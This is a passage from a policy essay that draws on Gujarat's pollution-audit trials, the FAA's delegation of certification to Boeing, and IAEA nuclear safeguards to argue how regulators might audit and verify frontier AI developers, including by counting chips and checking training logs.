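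The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings for that pollutant, which put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant agreement on average, though overstated readings could cancel understated ones.

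### False reports and actual pollution

The table gives the main results. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the new system | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as compliant | 29% | −23 points | −31 to −16 |
| Readings falsely reported as just under the limit | 27% | −19 points | −25 to −12 |
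| Auditors' readings minus colleges' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | +0.21 | +0.07 to +0.35 |
| Actual pollution, in standard deviations | | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Water pollution only | | −0.30 | −0.61 to +0.01 |
| Air pollution only | | −0.05 | −0.16 to +0.06 |
| Readings actually within the limit | 57% | +3 points | −3 to +8 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. However, auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent there.

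Better auditors joining the new system does not explain the result. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and a given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. That supports Hume's advice to design offices without relying on good character. When the researchers repeated this comparison against the colleges' readings, on a much smaller sample, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant.

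The evidence on pollution is weaker. The researchers measured it about six months after the last audits, and the whole reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, says that plants cut emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 per cent, but the trial found no clear effect on air pollution.

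An honest audit report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. According to the board's records, a reading less than one and a half times the limit led to a closure warning or a cut-off of electricity or water in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for readings above ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit could therefore ignore an honest audit, and they apparently did. Better audits of an AI developer would similarly do little if nobody punished the violations that auditors found.

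Plants could also skip the audit. Under either system, about 30 per cent filed no report in a given year. Some had a good reason, such as having closed, but others risked the penalty, and under the old system the worst polluters seem to have been especially likely to do so. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on the day, much as KPMG could tidy its files once it knew which ones inspectors would read.

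### Which of the changes mattered

The trial changed who paid the auditor and three other things. Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the trial cannot show what payment from a pool achieves alone. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will get more business, even with some re-measurement. A randomly assigned auditor will skip the sampling if the fee does not cover it.

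There is some evidence on individual parts of the new system, though not from random assignment. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, a year before the accuracy bonus, so the bonus was not essential. When the bonus began, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, with a range of 0.08 to 0.44. Another change affecting those plants at the same time could have caused the rise, but there was no obvious one. Tentative evidence also suggests that re-measurement mattered. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks.

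An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are assigned. In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their own municipalities and began assigning them at random. The change reached municipalities at different times, and *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used those differences to estimate its effect. It found that random assignment broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and that municipalities ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt for years afterwards. The gains were larger where the risk of capture had been highest. They also rose with the auditors' expertise, so randomly assigning a weak auditor to a difficult client loses some of the benefit. The study suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the client helps even without the rest of the Gujarat package, although it was not a randomised trial and healthier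 finances are only an indirect sign of honest auditing.

### Extra inspections at random

Duflo and her colleagues ran a second experiment at the same time, on the board's own inspectors. It covered 960 plants, which the board had inspected about 1.2 times each in the year before. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) adds that a letter reminding plants of the emission limits had no significant effect.

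The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. When it chose, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers built a model of these choices and estimated that inspections chosen by the board led plants to cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on the model being right, unlike the finding that the extra visits had little effect. They also found that the board knew little about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

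Random choice helped in the audit experiment because it took the choice of auditor away from factories that wanted a lenient one. It achieved little in the inspection experiment, where the extra visits bypassed the judgement of a regulator that mostly chose well. An inspectorate for AI developers should probably also decide for itself where to look hardest. It would still need some random checks, because developers could learn to predict its choices and a captured inspectorate could choose to ignore violations.

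### Whether the reform lasted

The board approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015 that cited the study, according to 3ie, one of the study's funders. Since March 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* adds that independent technical staff check some reports at random, but says the fees come from a central pool "and/or" are fixed in advance. Gujarat may therefore have fixed the fees without separating auditors' pay from the plants they audit.

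It is unknown whether the audits stayed honest. J-PAL's account, updated in 2022, describes how the state adopted the reform but gives no later measurements of accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the results might fade, for instance if the people retaking the readings began to collude with the auditors.

India's national government adopted environmental auditing in August 2025 with the Environment Audit Rules. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that regulators can hire the auditors for inspections and industries can hire them to check their own compliance. Auditors may therefore still depend on industry for part of their income. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises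 the rules for gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority.

### From smokestacks to AI models

Gujarat was an unusually good place to check auditors because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant and a second team could measure the pollutants again with the same equipment. But a plant's emissions vary from day to day, so a single repeat measurement was weak evidence about any one auditor. The researchers could see the bias clearly only because they could compare more than a thousand pairs of readings.

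A second team can repeat some tests of AI models, such as whether a model gives useful help with building a weapon. The team needs the same version of the model, and it needs standing access because a developer that has to arrange each visit knows when the check is coming. Two honest teams may get different results if one is better at drawing out what the model can do, and there are too few major models each year for such differences to average out. A second team also cannot re-measure the judgement that a developer's safeguards are good enough.

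Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from 2012, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes conditions at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. A regulator could hide a known flaw in a test model, or a known gap in safety records, and see which auditors find it. This would work even with few clients, because the regulator can set as many tests as it can afford. The tests would measure an auditor's skill more than its honesty, unless the auditor believed the flaw belonged to a real client.

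The biggest weakness of random assignment is that it protects little when there are few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in 2009. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, the developer can win favour with all three, for example by hiring from each. Ranking so few auditors by accuracy would also be of little use. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, but these also give the client more time to win the auditor over.

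A fixed fee from a central pool does not depend on the number of clients, but setting it requires knowing what a thorough audit costs. The researchers could work that out from the board's charges for taking samples. AI audits have no comparable price list, and if the fee were too low, auditors would again write reports without taking measurements.

None of these remedies supplies missing expertise. Gujarat could draw on engineering colleges that already knew how to sample smoke and wastewater. When most experts work for the manufacturer, a regulator may be tempted to let them do the checking, as the American aviation regulator did at Boeing.

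## Safety checks delegated to the manufacturer: Boeing and the FAA

For airliners built in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to approve the design and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that each aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. Under delegated certification, the FAA lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the certification work and sign for it on the agency's behalf. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

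The FAA has delegated work in some form for more than 50 years, as have aviation authorities in other countries. It delegates because its staff is limited and the engineers who designed a new flight computer usually know the most about it. The FAA is supposed to hand over well-understood, low-risk items and keep whatever is new or critical to safety, but it remains responsible for all of them.

### Whom the company's checkers answer to

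Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them company employees, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a system of company units, which was fully in place by 2009. Under the new system, the FAA authorised the company, and an experienced company chose its unit's members with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, called authorised representatives. Boeing paid and supervised them, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through its managers and advisers. This spared the specialists many enquiries but cut them off from the people doing the checks.

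An engineer who had worked at Boeing under both the old and new systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would have made, and that this check no longer existed. Under the old system, however, the FAA once took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work had worried it.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, about half of them engineers, and each engineer oversaw more than 60 representatives. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

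### How MCAS outgrew its description

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using internal Boeing e-mails and interviews with the managers involved.

In 2011, facing competition from a new Airbus model, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines sat further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

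In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The system measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air with a single sensor, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing had built a gentler version for a military tanker, which used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

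Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." They put the plan to one of the authorised representatives, who agreed.

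Boeing's lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that the FAA had received this information. But after the redesign in 2016, Boeing did not update the certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots knew of the change from flight tests but did not tell the other offices. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked another FAA office for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an official who knew nothing of the redesign agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

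Meanwhile the FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing, going from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had originally kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS for its own approval. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft that March.

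The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Following the same process more strictly would therefore not have prevented the failure.

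### What the representatives knew

Several people at Boeing noticed part of the danger years before the crashes. The table lists what the committee found about the representatives and their advisers.

| Date | What they knew or asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 test, in internal documents from 2015 | A Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes 4 seconds | At least four representatives knew, and none told the FAA |
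| December 2015 | Could the failure of a single sensor affect MCAS? | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | What would faulty sensor data do, and could pilots cope with repeated activation? | A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty; the FAA did not hear of the concerns |
| August 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 |

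Not all of this broke the rules. The representatives had to check compliance with regulations, but no regulation specifically required them to tell the FAA about a worrying test result or an unanswered question. Some raised concerns inside Boeing rather than with the FAA, and colleagues explained those concerns away.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

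### Dependence on the company's expertise

The FAA came to depend on Boeing mainly for knowledge, whereas money explains much of the capture of auditors in the Enron and Gujarat cases. FAA engineers drew public salaries, but they needed Boeing to explain a design before they could decide which parts deserved scrutiny. An international review that the FAA commissioned suggested that the engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved. When a regulator does less checking, its staff can come to understand less, which strengthens the case for delegating the next task as well.

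The FAA's oversight of manufacturers had drawn warnings before the agency certified the MAX in March 2017. In 2015 the inspector general found that FAA oversight of company units often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors. In February 2017 unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to replace early checks with audits after certification. They argued that such audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that the office overseeing Boeing was already devoted to meeting Boeing's certification needs.

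Some specialists understood a problem well enough to object but were overruled. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts over lightning protection on another model, the 787. In a staff survey in 2019 and 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that outside pressure hindered safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. After the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

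### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each member of a company's unit and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law restored some of the direct contact with the FAA that the company units had removed, but the manufacturer still employs the people who check its work.

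In a February 2021 report, the inspector general warned that "much work remains", according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew-alerting systems after December 2022, but when the deadline arrived, Congress lifted it for the two MAX models still awaiting approval, in exchange for other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. The FAA approved one of them, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which triggered the fleet-wide requirements, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

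Minutes after take-off on 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody made the required record of this, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts had been put back.

The 2020 law dealt mainly with approving designs, but the missing bolts were a production failure. The case also suggests that ending delegation is not enough. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors, not Boeing's, had cleared this aircraft for delivery. By then the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been. An inspector on the factory floor might have noticed they were missing before the wall covered it. Mike Whitaker,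 then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories and capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap was a stronger sanction than Boeing had faced before. In 2015 the FAA had settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement, while Boeing's gross profits were billions of dollars a year. A production cap reduces a manufacturer's sales for as long as it lasts, and it limits the rushing that leads workers to skip steps.

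Pressure on the representatives continued after the law banned it. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to approve a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply.

That same month the FAA began to return some authority. Boeing and the agency alternated weeks doing the final checks on the MAX and on the 787, whose certificates the FAA had taken over in 2022 because of production faults. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue all the airworthiness certificates for both models (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the production cap had risen to 47 a month. The FAA said that its inspectors and Boeing's were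 making similar findings, and that its own could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

Moving inspectors to earlier stages makes sense after the door plug blowout. The evidence from the weekly turns is weaker. Unlike the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat, the turns compared different aircraft, and Boeing knew that its authority depended on the outcome. The result shows that Boeing's inspectors can match the FAA's when the FAA is watching closely, but not how they will behave in five years.

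### When delegation works

Supporters of delegation can point to a strong safety record. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years to 2018. American airlines had a single passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, a period when the FAA delegated extensively.

Delegation is therefore compatible with very safe flying. It is harder to say whether delegation contributed to that safety, because pilot training, better equipment and confidential incident reporting improved safety over the same decades. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated those flights.

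The stronger argument for delegation is that expertise is scarce. To replace Boeing's 1,500 representatives with its own staff, the FAA would have had to make its Boeing office more than 30 times larger and recruit many of the new staff from Boeing. Those recruits would have brought the company's outlook, and Boeing would have lost people who understood its designs. Some delegation is probably unavoidable in any industry where the manufacturer employs most of the experts.

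Nobody has compared good and bad delegation systematically, and the House committee examined only Boeing's unit. Still, the two best-known failures, MCAS and the 787's lithium batteries, both involved systems that were new to Boeing's airliners. Two of the batteries caught fire or overheated in January 2013. Accident investigators found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit and that the FAA had missed this. When a part resembles thousands of earlier ones, the regulator can use tested standards and its knowledge of past mistakes to judge a delegate's work without repeating it, but it has neither for a new system.

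The FAA's principle of keeping new and critical items for itself was sound. It failed because the FAA relied on Boeing to say what was new, even though Boeing could lose hundreds of millions of dollars depending on the answer. A regulator that delegates has to decide for itself which items are new and critical, and review that decision whenever the design changes. It also needs enough engineers to redo some of the delegated work and to take tasks back, and the people doing that work need to be able to raise doubts with the regulator without going through their managers.

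Much less of the work can suitably be delegated for frontier AI. Each major model may have abilities that its developer did not plan, and the standards for judging them are new. A regulator could reasonably let a developer's staff run routine tests and then repeat a sample itself. But it would repeat the arrangement that failed with MCAS if it let those staff decide whether a model has a dangerous new ability or good enough safeguards, or if it treated an approval as settled after the developer had retrained the model or given it access to new tools. The FAA had decades of experience and its own test pilots, and it still lost track of one function on one aircraft. A new AI regulator, used to the outside testing that developers now accept voluntarily, would start with far less knowledge.

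## Inspectors who assume concealment: nuclear safeguards

The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what was new about the 737 MAX. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, also starts from the inspected party's own declaration, but it plans its inspections as if the declaration might be false. It checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are making them from their civilian uranium and plutonium. Most countries accepted these checks, known as safeguards, by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

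According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, analysts map every plausible technical route by which a state could get enough material for one bomb, without considering whether it wants one. The standard inspection criteria assume that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon. The glossary also lists ways states might deceive inspectors, such as falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of a visit.

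### From declaration to dust sample

Under an inspection regime, the state first reports its nuclear material and the design of every facility that will hold it. Ideally, it submits each design as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then visit the site to check whether the building matches the design.

The operator keeps books much as a warehouse does. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the stock found at the next stocktaking. Inspectors compare the books with the state's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also compare each plant's record of shipments with the receiving plant's record of what arrived.

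Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent it. While the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors can assume that the contents are the same as when they last measured them. They call this continuity of knowledge, and if they lose it, they have to measure everything again.

Since the 1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the microscopic particles that work with uranium leaves behind. These are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a single particle is. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent in nature to about 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for bombs. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a Tehran workshop and renovated it first, but the wipes still picked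 up highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come on second-hand equipment from abroad, and later analysis largely supported this. A sample can therefore contradict a declaration without establishing what happened.

### How much can go missing

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which means uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn pure compounds of either into bomb components within one to three weeks. The goal is therefore to detect the loss of a significant quantity of such material within a month, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

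Measurement error makes that difficult at large plants. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, and its measurements have a standard error of 1 per cent, or 10 kg. The records will be off by several kilograms even if nobody has taken anything. To keep false alarms to one stocktaking in 20, inspectors can raise the alarm only when more than about 16.5 kg seems to be missing. The real loss has to be about 33 kg, or four significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. A loss of 8 kg would trigger it about one time in five.

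The general formula is E = 3.29 × σ × A, where E is the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect, σ is the relative error and A is the amount processed between stocktakings. For Rokkasho, a very large Japanese plant then starting up, a 1 per cent error gives 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. More frequent stocktaking helps less against small monthly thefts than against one large theft, because a small bias in the instruments adds up in the same way as the small thefts.

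Such gaps have occurred. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its sealed work cabinets and measure the powder stuck inside, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the shortfall public. Two years and $100 million later, the operator reported that it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the plutonium industry, complained that the IAEA was reluctant to treat unresolved gaps as violations. His figures are old, but the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) still held that inspectors could not confidently detect the loss of enough material for many bombs in time. Seals and cameras partly compensate for this weakness,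 and nobody has shown that anyone diverted plutonium from Tokai.

### Iraq, South Africa and the limits of a declaration

Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites regularly in the 1980s and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. Helped by intelligence and a defector, its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors had been visiting the declared buildings.

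The earlier inspectors had correctly checked whether any declared material was missing, but Iraq had mostly used sites and material that it never declared. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness if inspectors examined only the models and tests that it chose to list.

The IAEA began to revise its methods in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to sign. Under the protocol, a state reports more of its activities, including uranium mining, and inspectors can visit places beyond the declared nuclear sites at short notice. If the IAEA finds no sign of hidden activity anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and may reduce some routine inspections. By June 2026 it had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union. This approach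 resembles Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid, except that the inspectors search first and ease their scrutiny afterwards. The IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol cannot guarantee that inspectors find every secret site.

South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a state cooperates. It had built six nuclear bombs, took them apart around the time it joined the treaty in 1991, and admitted this publicly only in 1993. It had also destroyed many of the weapons documents. Because the bombs no longer existed, inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared this with the stock South Africa handed over. The government let them visit the sites they asked for and talk to former staff, and they found no sign that anything was missing.

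South Africa's government wanted the world to believe it, so its case is weak evidence of how inspectors would do against a hostile government. But it does show the value of routine records. Years of plant logs are hard to falsify consistently, and an AI developer also produces many such records, from electricity bills to computing cluster logs.

### Iran since 2021

Iran has tested the safeguards regime hardest. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters'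 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

When the attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 per cent enrichment, the full stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency can no longer say how large the stock is or where it is. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

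In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed on inspection procedures in September but cancelled the agreement in November. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its field work in Iran. In June President Trump said that Iran had agreed to inspections, but Iranian officials said they had decided nothing (Sim 2026, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*). As of mid-November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By then, inspectors had not seen some of Iran's nuclear material for 17 months, although they are meant to detect any loss of it within one month.

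Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspections legally untenable and practically impossible. The IAEA's director general replies that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning, and the strikes of June 2025 left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities untouched. But Iran has a legitimate concern that the safeguards regime cannot easily answer, because a full account of where its uranium is would help anyone planning the next attack as well as inspectors. AI developers have a milder version of this worry, since an inspector who can see their models and data centres might leak trade secrets or give thieves a way in. They would have good reason to resist an inspectorate that could not keep such information safe.

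### Detecting a breach and acting on it

Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991. They also failed to detect Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile opposition group revealed in 2002. The remedy for such failures is better access and better instruments, and the Additional Protocol provides some of both.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, but samples suggested that it had done so several times. It refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

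The IAEA can report a breach but cannot punish one. When its board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. In September 2026, 15 months after finding a breach, the board reported Iran again by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any Security Council action (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Better uranium measurements would not have changed how Security Council members vote.

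In this respect an AI developer should be much easier to oversee than a state. It is a company under national law, so a regulator with the right powers could fine it or block a model's release without asking a foreign government. A government might still protect a company it considers vital to national power, which would work much like a veto. Writing the consequences of refusing access into law beforehand would therefore help, because inspectors wouldn't have to win a political argument each time a developer kept them out.

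### Applying the method to computing power

Several researchers have proposed checking AI development through the chips it runs on. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. A small number of factories make them, and they fill large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Chips are therefore the closest thing in AI to plutonium, because they are a scarce physical input that inspectors can count.

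*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out the basic procedure. Inspectors first locate the chips, either through owners' declarations and site visits or by monitoring the factories. They then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately wherever inspectors have access, but the later stages depend on less mature technology.

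One such technology is attested hardware, meaning chips that use a secret key to sign statements about themselves. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 km from the server. The check depends on keeping the key secret, because somebody who extracts it can answer from anywhere.

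Inspectors could also check logs of training runs. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether the results matched the saved copies, much like the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat. To do this, inspectors would need some access to the developer's data and methods.

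The most demanding plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would put inspectors into declared data centres to check continuously how the chips are used, and cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent. If the treaty's technical body decided that its methods could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Uncertainty would therefore count against the inspected party, whereas under nuclear safeguards Iran has kept its uranium while inspectors have remained uncertain.

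The table sets out what an inspector could confirm about a developer without taking its word.

| Fact | How to check it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared data centre holds | Count them, watch them with cameras, compare with the chip maker's sales records | Feasible now, given access |
| Whether the developer has a secret data centre | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use, missing chips | Works for large sites, poorly for many small ones |
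| The most computation it could have done | Multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time | Gives a ceiling, not the purpose |
| Whether a training run matches its log | Repeat random stretches | Misses runs on chips that nobody knows about |
| Whether the model in use is the one that outsiders tested | Compare digital fingerprints of the two files on attested hardware | Shows that they match, not that the model is safe |
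| What the model can do | Test the model itself | Chip records give only a rough indication |
| Whether the safeguards are good enough, or staff withheld a bad result | Read documents and question people | No hardware check can settle it |

The facts near the top are useful even to a regulator without a treaty. If a developer says it is not training a larger model, the regulator could check that claim against the developer's chip count. If the developer rents computing power, the company that provides it has a second set of records. The questions that mattered most at Boeing, about what the staff knew and whether the design was safe, are at the bottom.

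A counting error matters less for chips used in training than for plutonium. If a training run needs 10,000 chips for 30 days and a developer hides 1 per cent of them, those 100 chips would need more than eight years to do the same work. This advantage disappears once a model exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and 100 hidden chips may be enough.

### Why critics find the comparison weak

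The most basic objection to using nuclear safeguards as a model for AI oversight is that plutonium cannot be copied. All nuclear accounting relies on the fact that when a bomb's worth of material leaves a plant, it is missing from the plant. A trained model is a set of files, so someone can copy it without removing the original or moving any chips.

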